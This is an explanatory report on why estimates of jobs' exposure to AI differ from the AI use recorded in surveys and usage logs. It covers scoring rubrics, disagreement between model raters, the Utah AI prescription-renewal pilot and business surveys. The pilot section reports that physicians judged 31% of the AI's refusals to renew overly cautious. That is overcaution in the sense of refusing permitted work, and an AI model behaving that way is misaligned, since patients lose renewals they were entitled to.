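# Why measures of job exposure to AI differ from the AI use seen inside organisations

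## What is the difference between being exposed to AI and using it?

A job's exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is how much of its work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. AI use, or adoption, is what workers and organisations do with it in practice. Researchers estimate exposure by rating written descriptions of work. They measure use by surveying firms and workers, or by sorting the records that AI companies keep of their customers' requests.

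These methods give very different results. For computer and mathematical occupations in the United States, one widely used exposure score puts 94% of tasks within reach of large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), writing for Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that work-related use of Claude covered only 33% of the tasks in those occupations.

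The gap between exposure and use matters for forecasts of how AI will affect employment. It also matters for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces the human participation on which these depend. Both kinds of forecast depend on assumptions about how soon AI will do the work it is capable of doing.

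### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study technology usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A new machine or program replaces people in some of those tasks and helps them with others, so its effect on the job depends on the mix. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) traces this view to 2003 work by David Autor and colleagues. In teaching, for example, AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom.

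Estimates of exposure depend on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne gave each of 702 occupations a probability of computerisation. Arntz and colleagues found in 2016 that such estimates shrink substantially once researchers allow for the variety of tasks within an occupation.

Most task descriptions come from O\*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its current release holds 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles, along with ratings of each task's importance and frequency. For example, O\*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 20 tasks for medical assistants, an occupation with about 811,000 US workers in 2024. The tasks include changing dressings, collecting blood samples, scheduling appointments and completing insurance forms. Another is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription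 information to pharmacies".

Researchers had two reasons to score tasks for exposure to AI. First, earlier automation mostly displaced routine work, whereas LLMs can affect work that demands a good deal of thought, so the older rankings of vulnerable jobs were a poor guide. Second, trade policy and the business cycle also affect unemployment and could hide a modest effect of AI. Researchers therefore compare workers in more exposed jobs with workers in less exposed ones, which requires a score for every job.

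Tyna Eloundou and colleagues supplied the best-known scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They asked whether an LLM could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality, and gave the top score to tasks where it could do so without extra software. The drug-refill task received the top score. Massenkoff and McCrory thought this rating correctly described what an LLM could in theory speed up, but Anthropic had not observed Claude performing the task.

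Earlier research on offshoring gives reason to be cautious about exposure scores. A prominent study, which the same two researchers cite, identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

### From possibility to reliance

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) sorts measures of AI at work into four layers: what AI can do, what existing tools make usable, what workers use, and what workers have committed to AI. Each layer is roughly contained in the one before, because some capabilities never become products and some products go unused. For an organisation, it also matters whether it acts on the AI's results without a person approving each one, which adds a fifth layer.

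1. Feasibility: an AI system could do the task, or greatly speed it up.
2. Availability: a usable product exists for the task.
3. Use: someone in the organisation uses AI for the task.
4. Delegation: the organisation hands the task to AI, so that a person no longer performs it, though a person may still check the result.
5. Reliance: the organisation acts on the AI's results as a matter of course.

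A task can stop at any of them, and the refill task shows how.

A general chatbot can read a list of medicines and draft an answer to a patient, but renewing a prescription takes more than that. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes the system that Doctronic, a US health technology company, built for Utah residents. The patient confirms their identity, and the chatbot asks about their prescriptions and medical history. It then looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to a doctor. Without connections to the database and pharmacy, a chatbot could not complete the renewal, however good its medical knowledge, and the task would remain one that AI could feasibly do but isn't yet doing.

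People also disagree about what a usable product needs. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the state should require the system to have access to the patient's existing health record. Use also depends on permission. The pilot began in January 2026 under a waiver of state rules, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part in renewal decisions.

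Even when a product exists, a clinic may have little use for it. *Physicians' Experiences Using Secure Messaging for Diabetes Management* describes how two hospital systems handle refills without one. Their software passes each request to staff, who compare it with the patient's medication list and check that laboratory results are up to date. One physician said that a doctor could then authorise five medications with a single click. A clinic that already works this way has less time to save than the task description suggests, so the product may well be available for the task but go unused.

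People can also use AI for a task without delegating the task to it. For example, a medical assistant might ask a chatbot whether two drugs interact, then handle the refill request as before. Researchers call this kind of use augmentation, and they call it automation when the AI carries out the task itself.

Records of AI use often do not show how far an organisation has adopted AI. One task may spread over several sessions, and one session may mix several tasks. A prompt also takes very little effort to write, so, as Lee and colleagues point out, the same log entry could come from idle experiment or from real dependence. They looked for stronger evidence in about 888,000 files that practitioners had published to configure AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work towards a goal. Someone who writes such a file has deliberately chosen to give the AI a piece of work, but the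 file does not show whether an employer runs the agent every day or trusts its output.

The Utah pilot reached delegation but went no further for at least its first seven months. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, said that "the AI is still doing all the work". But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* required a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) had described a plan for physicians to review the AI's output for the first 250 patients.

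Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians judged 31% of those refusals overly cautious. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements, so the figures are weak evidence of safety. They are better evidence that the pilot still relied on physicians' labour, since a doctor looked at every case.

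Reliance would begin with the planned second phase, when the company would check only 10% of cases. An organisation can also take back work it has handed over. After safety concerns, several medications, including a drug for irregular heartbeats, were removed from the list that the system could renew.

### How delegation differs from exposure

Exposure scores do not distinguish a task that AI speeds up from a task that AI takes over. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño separate exposure, where AI helps with a task that stays with its owner, from delegation, where the task changes owner. A radiologist may write a report much faster with an LLM, but a licensed radiologist must still read the images and sign, so the task has high exposure but is hard to delegate fully. They give reconciling a bank statement against a ledger as the opposite case. A chatbot that could only talk saved little time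 on this task, whereas an agent with access to both systems can complete it.

To estimate how much work falls on each side, they had two language models rate 18,796 tasks on a four-level scale:

- no meaningful role for AI;
- augmentation, in which a person performs the task with step-by-step help;
- partial delegation, in which an agent completes substantial parts but a person must still perform an essential step or review the work before use;
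- full delegation, in which a person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

On this scale, the refill pilot's first phase looks like partial delegation, since a doctor reviewed each result before the pharmacy acted on it. Weighted by employment across 146 countries, 35.2% of working time in 2026 went to tasks open to at least partial delegation, and only 2.5% to tasks open to full delegation. The raters did not consider what employers do or what the law allows, so both figures measure technical possibility and belong with the exposure scores, at the feasibility end of the five steps.

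The distinction matters less for ranking occupations than the radiology and banking examples suggest. Across occupations, the new delegation scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Jobs with much exposed work are mostly the jobs with much delegable work. But highly correlated measures can still differ greatly in level, as the gap between 35.2% and 2.5% shows, and a forecast of how much human work will disappear depends on the level.

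### Three explanations for a gap

A task can have a high exposure score and little recorded use because the score is wrong, the measure of use is wrong, or both are right and something limits use. The refill task offers some support for each explanation.

One objection to the score is that approving a refill may take medical judgment. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" so that the prescriber can adjust doses and catch side effects or new drug interactions. If so, a one-line task statement makes the work look simpler than it is. The database's word "authorize" is also ambiguous, because it covers both a clerical job and a medical decision, usually handled by different people. Medical assistants cannot prescribe, as LibreTexts' *Medical Assistants Role in Prescriptions* explains.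 In most states they may prepare a prescription for a provider to sign, and some states let them send unchanged refills to a pharmacy under supervision. A rater who pictured the clerical job could reasonably give the task full marks, while one who pictured the medical decision might hesitate to do so.

The board's argument is a stronger objection to full delegation than to the exposure score. Eloundou and colleagues asked only whether AI could halve the time at equal quality, and a doctor who still makes the decision might work twice as fast with its help. Much depends on the standard of quality the AI has to equal. *Implementation of an Integrated, Clinical Decision Support Tool* says a conscientious reviewer would check the date of the last visit, the laboratory monitoring and earlier notes, but is unlikely to do so when requests pile up and the software gives no support. Physicians in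 *How Physicians Renew Electronic Prescriptions in Primary Care* likewise regarded renewal as a therapeutic decision, but lack of time and disorganised records had turned it into a largely technical task. A hurried approval is much easier to match than a careful review, and the score does not show which of the two the rater had in mind.

The problem may instead be how use is measured. Anthropic could see only what people did with Claude, and its data came from four earlier reports. By the time it published its finding in March 2026, Doctronic's system had been live in Utah for about two months. That small pilot would hardly change a national estimate, but it shows how a task can be missing from one company's records while AI performs it somewhere else. A usage figure alone doesn't show why usage is low. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), which presents its own exposure index, says low usage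 may reflect limited applicability, slow adoption, the coverage of the platform, or use elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is friction, meaning anything that stops people from handing a technically feasible task to AI. Anthropic lists legal constraints, software requirements and human verification among the likely causes, and the refill task faces all three. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, the system needs connections to pharmacies and their data, and doctors still check its decisions. In Utah, the product went live only after the state agreed to waive its rules, which suggests that the law was a real obstacle. This is weaker evidence about other places, where clinics might decline the product even if the law allowed it.

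A forecast depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the scores are too high, part of the gap is work that AI cannot yet do well, and wider adoption will not close that part. If surveys and usage records miss a lot of AI use, the gap is smaller than it looks. If friction is slowing adoption, use could rise suddenly, because a new law, a software connection or a cheaper way of checking results could let organisations use AI for a task that had been feasible for years. The sections below test all three explanations, beginning with the scores.

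## How are exposure scores built, and what do they leave out?

An exposure score combines a description of work, usually from O\*NET, with a judgement about what AI can do. Researchers have drawn that judgement from patents, surveys of the public, people who work with AI and, since 2023, increasingly from language models.

### Scores that predate ChatGPT

Three older indices are still in use, and *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven exposure models, including all three.

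Michael Webb built his exposure scores from patents, which record what inventors are trying to make a technology do. His method extracts verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from AI patents and from O\*NET's task descriptions. A task scores highly if its pairs are common in the patents. This method can detect a technology before anyone sells it, but a patent does not show that the invention works.

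Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock had online workers rate activities by how well they suit machine learning, in which a program learns from examples. The workers looked for properties such as digital inputs and clear feedback on whether an answer is right, both of which card fraud detection has. This approach fitted systems that needed training for each job, whereas an LLM can draft an office's letters without being trained on that office's files. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) found that higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed to LLMs, contrary to what similar ratings had shown for machine learning.

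Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans based their index on human abilities instead of tasks. They chose ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and asked 2,000 people in the United States, 200 for each application, whether it could be used for each of 52 abilities in O\*NET. They combined the answers with O\*NET's ratings of how much each occupation relies on each ability, then rescaled the results for 774 occupations to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An occupation that scores 0 therefore has average exposure. The index can be used to rank lawyers above roofers, but it doesn't measure how much of a lawyer's work AI could do.

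*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) still used this index, alongside the 2023 LLM scores, to compare working conditions in 754 US occupations. Yu points out that both rely on O\*NET, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of a decade of exposure measures, in which Morgan Frank and colleagues found that the measures correlated weakly with one another and sometimes negatively.

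### The 2023 rubric and its three scores

Eloundou and colleagues asked a narrower question: could an LLM halve the time at equal quality? They put it to raters for 19,265 O\*NET tasks and 2,087 broader work activities. Equal quality meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. There were three main labels:

- E0, no exposure: the LLM saves little time or lowers the quality.
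- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, at least halves the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the LLM alone would not halve the time, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

Raters marked tasks that needed image capabilities separately, as E3, and the researchers then merged these into E2.

To score an occupation, the researchers took the share of its tasks with each label and combined the shares in three ways. Alpha (α) equals E1, beta (β) equals E1 + 0.5 × E2, and zeta (ζ) equals E1 + E2. Most later studies use beta.

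Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks of equal weight, of which 6 are E1, 8 are E2 and 6 are E0. Its scores are:

- α = 6/20 = 0.30
- β = (6 + 0.5 × 8)/20 = 0.50
- ζ = (6 + 8)/20 = 0.70

The three lines cover the same work and the same AI. They differ only in how much the eight E2 tasks count towards the score, which determines whether the job looks lightly or heavily exposed.

Different mixes of tasks can produce the same middle score, β. An occupation with ten E1 tasks and ten E0 tasks would also score 0.50, as would one with 20 E2 tasks, even though a chatbot alone wouldn't halve the time needed for any of them. Nor is β a measure of the share of working time that AI would save. If the 20 tasks in the original example took equally long, halving the time spent on the six E1 tasks would save 15% of the total, and building the software needed for the E2 tasks would raise the saving to 35%.

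National figures also depend on how much weight added software gets. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to an LLM alone, but up to 49% did when the researchers counted added software in full. The widely quoted figure of 19% uses β, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* used five different weights for E2 to recalculate how many US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5. The table gives the results for the 2023 labels and for a 2026 re-rating by seven AI models.

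| Weight on E2 | 2023 labels (millions of workers) | 2026 re-rating (millions of workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 labels of what AI can do, changing only the weight raises the count more than thirteenfold. Eloundou and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 to allow for the extra investment that new software requires. According to the 2026 re-rating study, no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to call exposure.

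*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) is the only attempt to estimate the weight. It compares exposure ratings of British jobs with workers' own reports of using AI. The weight that fitted those reports averaged about a third, excluding one outlying rater, although for six of the nine raters the margin of error included 0.5. The estimate measures how far workers already use AI for such tasks, not how many of the tasks AI could do if somebody built the software.

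The 50% time threshold also has a large effect on the totals. Eloundou and colleagues called it somewhat arbitrary. When Henseke and colleagues raised their own threshold from 25% to 50%, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs hardly changed.

### What the rubric omits

A task can receive the top label even if no sensible employer would hand it to AI, because the rubric leaves out several things that an employer would have to consider:

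- Price: raters estimate the time saved, without subtracting what the AI and its surrounding software cost to buy, build and run.
- Permission: a task can count as exposed where the law or a professional body reserves it for a person.
- Checking: the output has to be good enough, but raters do not separately estimate the effort of finding out whether it is.
- Data access: E2 credits software that someone could develop, whether or not a particular employer could give it the records it needs.
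- Dependence between tasks: raters judge each task alone, although the result of one is often the starting point for another.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged most of these omissions, describing their measure as an estimate of technical capacity and making no prediction about when anyone would adopt the technology. But both the human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble setting adoption aside when a rule or norm calls for human oversight of a task, or when several people would have to change their habits, as with meetings. The scores therefore probably reflect, to an unknown degree, some of the obstacles to adoption that they are supposed to exclude.

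Dependence matters most when tasks follow one another. If AI can do the first three steps of a five-step process, the work changes hands once. If it can do the first, third and fifth, the work changes hands four times, and someone has to prepare or explain it at each handover. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Lund and colleagues cite a model by Mert Demirer and colleagues in which AI carries out unbroken chains of steps and firms regroup the remaining steps into new jobs. In that model, a task's position matters as well as whether AI can do it.

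O\*NET's lists leave out knowledge that workers cannot easily put into words, and Lund and colleagues found no separate category for the data workers whose labour goes into training AI. The 2023 scores give an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones but don't otherwise account for how important each task is, so barbers come out as reasonably exposed.

Outside the United States, researchers first have to match their country's occupations to American ones. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could cover only occupations with a clean match in their Danish study of chatbot adoption.

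### How much the rater matters

The 2023 scores come in two versions, one from people and one from GPT-4. For the human version, the researchers labelled the clearly physical activities themselves, and annotators with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models labelled the rest. The annotators knew LLMs well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They also mostly could not see which occupation an activity belonged to, even though the work can differ between occupations. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who hands over cash and an online merchant who never meets the customer.

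People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed (E1) in 80.8% of cases, which is not much more often than they would by chance. Each gave the E1 label to about 15% of tasks, and two raters who did so at random would agree roughly 75% of the time. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for E1 and 0.59 for β. Averaging tasks into occupations made the two sets of ratings look much more alike.

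Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, tested how exposure scores change when a different model does the rating. They gave the 2023 rubric and the same task descriptions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and compared the results with the original GPT-4 ratings. Depending on the model, between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks were rated as exposed, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% as high risk. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranked them much lower.

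Differences of this size can change a study's result. Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis of labour-market changes in more and less exposed places with each model's scores. At county level, one model's scores produced a statistically significant negative effect, while another's produced a positive effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Yin said that the models' rankings of occupations "barely correlate with each other". Henseke and colleagues found much more agreement when they had nine models from three companies rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups. The rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. But the absolute scores differed so much that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averaged the scores of eight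 models because the models disagreed on absolute levels.

The conflict over rankings may be partly due to how the question was asked. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric requires a single label, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for a probability for each label. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the Eloundou rubric, the agreement between its answers and its own earlier ratings was only 0.57, lower than the agreement between any two of the nine models. They also used broader categories than O\*NET's tasks, which makes it easier to agree on an order.

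Exposure measures can also agree partly because some jobs are easy to classify. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored O\*NET tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Tasks that the rating model classed as physically infeasible for AI received a zero. The scores' broad relationship with general measures of AI exposure held whichever of three models did the rating, although the level of the scores depended on the model. Some of that agreement may come from separating desk work from manual work, which most people could do without an index.

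Averaging the ratings of several models reduces the effect of their disagreements. In the British study, reliability rose from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of nine. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and such an error is plausible because their training data probably include the same articles about which jobs AI will affect. Newer models may also have been trained on accounts of how people use AI, in which case their ratings of what is possible would partly reflect what is already common. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because it uses AI to measure exposure to AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* goes further and calls exposure scores conjecture, not measurement. That seems too harsh for the rankings, which several models can largely reproduce, but fair for any single national total.

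### Giving the rater evidence

One proposed remedy is to give AI raters published evidence. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) presents a system that searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to each task. Three AI models then rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using these passages and facts about the workplace, such as how often the job involves face-to-face discussion.

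Without this evidence, changing only the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers, altered the label for more than 20% of the combinations. With the evidence, the figure fell below 1.6%. Where the two methods disagreed, people and AI judges preferred the label based on evidence in over 72% of cases.

Stable labels can still be wrong. A model that reads the same five passages each time is likely to give the same label, and news about AI products may be promotional. The preference result also calls for caution. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the same three researchers declined to treat side-by-side comparisons from the development stage as evidence, because they had selected the items.

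That later study separated the effect of the extra material more carefully. Seven models rated every task twice, once with and once without the passages, workplace facts and instructions to break the task into parts. The material lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311 and reduced the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, but it did not make the models better at ranking tasks. The models received all three additions together, so the design cannot show which one made the difference.

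### Do the 2023 scores understate what AI can do now?

The 2023 raters had in mind a chatbot that handled text and code. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, so some tasks that once needed special software now count as directly exposed. Lund and colleagues note that a general index of the best models' capabilities has risen by about 26% since the original ratings, though nobody can convert that rise into a number of tasks.

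The old scores probably understate direct exposure. GPT-4 gave the E1 label to 13.5% of tasks, and six of the seven models in the 2026 re-rating gave it to more. When only direct exposure counts, the number of workers in highly exposed occupations rises from 5.5 million to 13.9 million (first row of the table). The seven models were also fairly small, so their ratings may understate what larger systems can do.

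It is much less clear that β is too low, because it already gave half credit for software that did not exist. GPT-4 had put 41.4% of tasks in the classes that depend on added software or vision. When given evidence, the 2026 models put only 12% to 24% there, which brought the average score slightly below the 2023 average of 0.348. Without the evidence, the score was well above that average. Yin and colleagues' range of 14% to 51% also spans GPT-4's original average. They warn that running the old rubric on a new model introduces its own biases, so a change in the scores does not necessarily reflect progress in AI.

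Scores for individual occupations rose or fell by a lot. In a version of the 2026 index that the researchers also adjusted to match Claude usage, paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Anyone who relies on the old scores may be looking at the wrong jobs, even if the national average is about right.

Usage data provide a rough check on what the 2023 raters missed. Anthropic found that tasks with a β of zero accounted for only 3% of observed Claude use. That share would probably be larger if chatbots had become useful for much of the work the raters had ruled out. These data provide little evidence about tasks that people do with other products or have not yet tried to give to AI.

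A more direct approach is to give AI the work and judge the result. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, tests AI agents on real remote-work projects. When it appeared in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The test does not depend on a model's rating of its own abilities, and researchers can repeat it on newer agents.

How E2 tasks are counted also affects the gap between exposure and use. Anthropic counts a task as feasible whether its β is 0.5 or 1, so its measure includes tasks that in 2023 needed software nobody had yet built. Where that software is still missing, low AI use is not evidence that workers or employers are rejecting tools they could use.

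## How many organisations use AI, and why do surveys disagree?

At the end of 2025, about 18% of US firms used AI, about 41% of US workers used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) in their jobs, and about 78% of US workers worked at firms that used AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared these results for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They come from three surveys:

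- Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS): every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends questions to about 200,000 businesses. In late 2025, about 20,000 replied each time.
- Real-Time Population Survey: every quarter, researchers ask individuals whether they use generative AI at work and elsewhere.
- Survey of Business Uncertainty: the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior leaders of US firms. It asked them about AI in November 2025.

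Results from other sources differ just as much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of senior executives in four countries. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) uses the UK government's telephone interviews with businesses, and Ingham (2026) reports the result in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. Ramp, a US company that provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, examines what its customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

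| Source | Period | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | US businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workers | Use of generative AI at work | 41% of workers |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | Senior leaders of US firms | Use by the firm | 78% of workers (employment-weighted) |
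| *Firm Data on AI* | November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use by the firm | 69% of firms |
| UK government | January to April 2026 | 3,503 UK businesses | Use by the business | 32% of businesses |
| Eurostat | Around early 2025 | Firms with at least 10 employees | Use of any of eight listed technologies | About 20% of firms (estimate) |
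| Ramp | October 2026 | Ramp's US business customers | Any payment for AI that month | 56.8% of customers |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% of respondents |

### Two changes to the Census question

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". At first, 3.7% said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). By late 2025 the figure had reached about 10%.

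The U.S. Census Bureau deliberately worded its survey question on AI use narrowly. The question covered AI used in production, not for simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* says the question also left out AI that helps with hiring, accounting or project management.

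In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the next result was 17.3%. The figure rose by less than two percentage points over the following four months, which suggests that the new wording, rather than a sudden uptake of AI, had raised the result.

The effect varied by industry. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 percentage points), but by only 47% in professional services such as law and accounting (10.6 percentage points, from a much higher starting rate). A factory that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. A consultancy sells much of what it writes, so more of its AI use probably already counted under the old question.

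The new question is a better guide to whether firms use AI at all, but its results cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. A Census economist told Ramp that they had opposed the change because the Bureau would lose its record of growth since 2023. The claim that US adoption rose from 3.7% to 25% in three years combines answers to two different questions. With the broader wording, adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

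The Bureau changed the form again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new question, which is about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The two-week window and the reference to any business function stayed the same.

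The new name has made no visible difference so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census series, lists 24.6% for the last survey under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two. Each group of businesses answers every twelve weeks, so it is fairer to compare each result with the one twelve weeks earlier. Over twelve weeks, the rate rose by 2.4 and 2.6 points in the two surveys that used the new name, compared with 2.1 to 3.2 points in the four surveys before them.

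Two surveys are not much evidence, and the Bureau changed the examples at the same time, from technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition to mostly business uses such as marketing, coding and customer service. The new examples may remind people of AI use they would otherwise have forgotten, which could hide any confusion about the name.

### Counting firms and counting workers

About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but these firms employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. In the Census data that Willison charted, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with between 21% and 24% in each size group below 50 employees. These rates are averages over the six surveys to early October 2026.

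Estimates of AI use can differ greatly depending on what a survey counts. Suppose an economy has 100 firms, of which 90 have 5 staff each and 10 have 255 each. If 18 of the small firms and 8 of the large ones use AI, then 26% of firms use it, but those firms employ 71% of all staff. If half the staff at those firms use AI, then 35.5% of all staff use it.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
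| Firms | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Staff | 450 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Firms that use AI | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Staff at those firms | 90 | 2,040 | 2,130 |
| Staff who use AI themselves | 45 | 1,020 | 1,065 |

This gives three adoption rates for the same economy:

- Firm adoption = 26/100 = 26%
- Employment-weighted adoption = 2,130/3,000 = 71%
- Worker adoption = 1,065/3,000 = 35.5%, or about 36%

These results resemble the real American figures of 18%, 78% and 41%, and Allen thinks differences in firm size probably explain a considerable share of the gap between the two business surveys. But Census Bureau data suggest that the share is fairly small. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, Kathryn Bonney and colleagues weighted the BTOS answers by employment, which raised the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. That accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the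 BTOS and the executive survey.

The example reaches 71% because eight of its ten large firms use AI. In the BTOS data for December 2025 to May 2026, only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from different estimates of the share of large employers that use AI, which weighting cannot resolve.

Allen suggests several other causes. Businesses that answer the BTOS may still think the Census Bureau is asking only about substantial use, because the survey's original question was narrow. Some respondents do not know what their colleagues do, and in late 2025, 10% to 11% chose "do not know". Senior executives should know more about the whole firm, but they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. The BTOS question also covers only two weeks, so it can miss a firm that uses AI occasionally.

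### AI use that employers miss

Anyone who uses AI in their job works somewhere that AI is in use, whether or not the employer knows. If business surveys recorded all of this use, employment-weighted adoption (the share of workers whose employer uses AI) would be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI themselves. But the weighted BTOS figure is 32%, while 41% of workers reported using generative AI at work. Even the share who had used it in the previous week, 35%, is higher than the BTOS figure.

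Part of this difference may arise because a survey of individuals also reaches government employees and others outside the businesses in the BTOS. The difference would also arise if employers overlook some of their staff's AI use.

Some of that use is unsanctioned, meaning that staff use AI without their employer's approval and sometimes without its knowledge. For example, an office worker might paste a report into a free chatbot to get a summary. The worker would report using AI, but the manager could honestly say that the firm did not, and the firm would have no record of paying for it. Early surveys by the Conference Board in 2023 and by Microsoft and LinkedIn in 2024 found a good deal of such use.

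Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report such high adoption. That argument is reasonable for the executive survey but less convincing for the BTOS, where reported adoption is still lower than the use workers report. Executives may also know about AI use they have not approved, so a high rate in their survey does not show that employers approve most use.

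Surveys can also miss AI built into other software. An accounting program may use AI to sort invoices, and a recruitment system may use it to rank applicants, without anyone at the firm thinking of either as an AI tool. According to Ramp, the old BTOS wording missed this kind of software, among other uses. The broader question lets a firm count it, but only if the person filling in the form realises it is AI.

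Embedded AI makes delegation especially hard to estimate. People usually know when they are using a chatbot because they have to open it and type a request. Software that sorts invoices in the background can take over a task without anyone making a request, and the people who work around it may be the least likely to report it.

### Why US firms appear to trail European ones

Surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, whereas surveys of firms have found the reverse. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this conflict mainly to differences in the questions. Until November 2025, American firms answered a single question about using AI to produce goods or services. European firms see a list of eight technologies, including speech and image recognition, and report whether they use any of them for any business purpose.

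Only about 21% of European firms that use AI use it for production processes, compared with 35% for marketing and sales, 31% for organising the business and 23% for accounting. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services, so its old question would have missed many of these firms.

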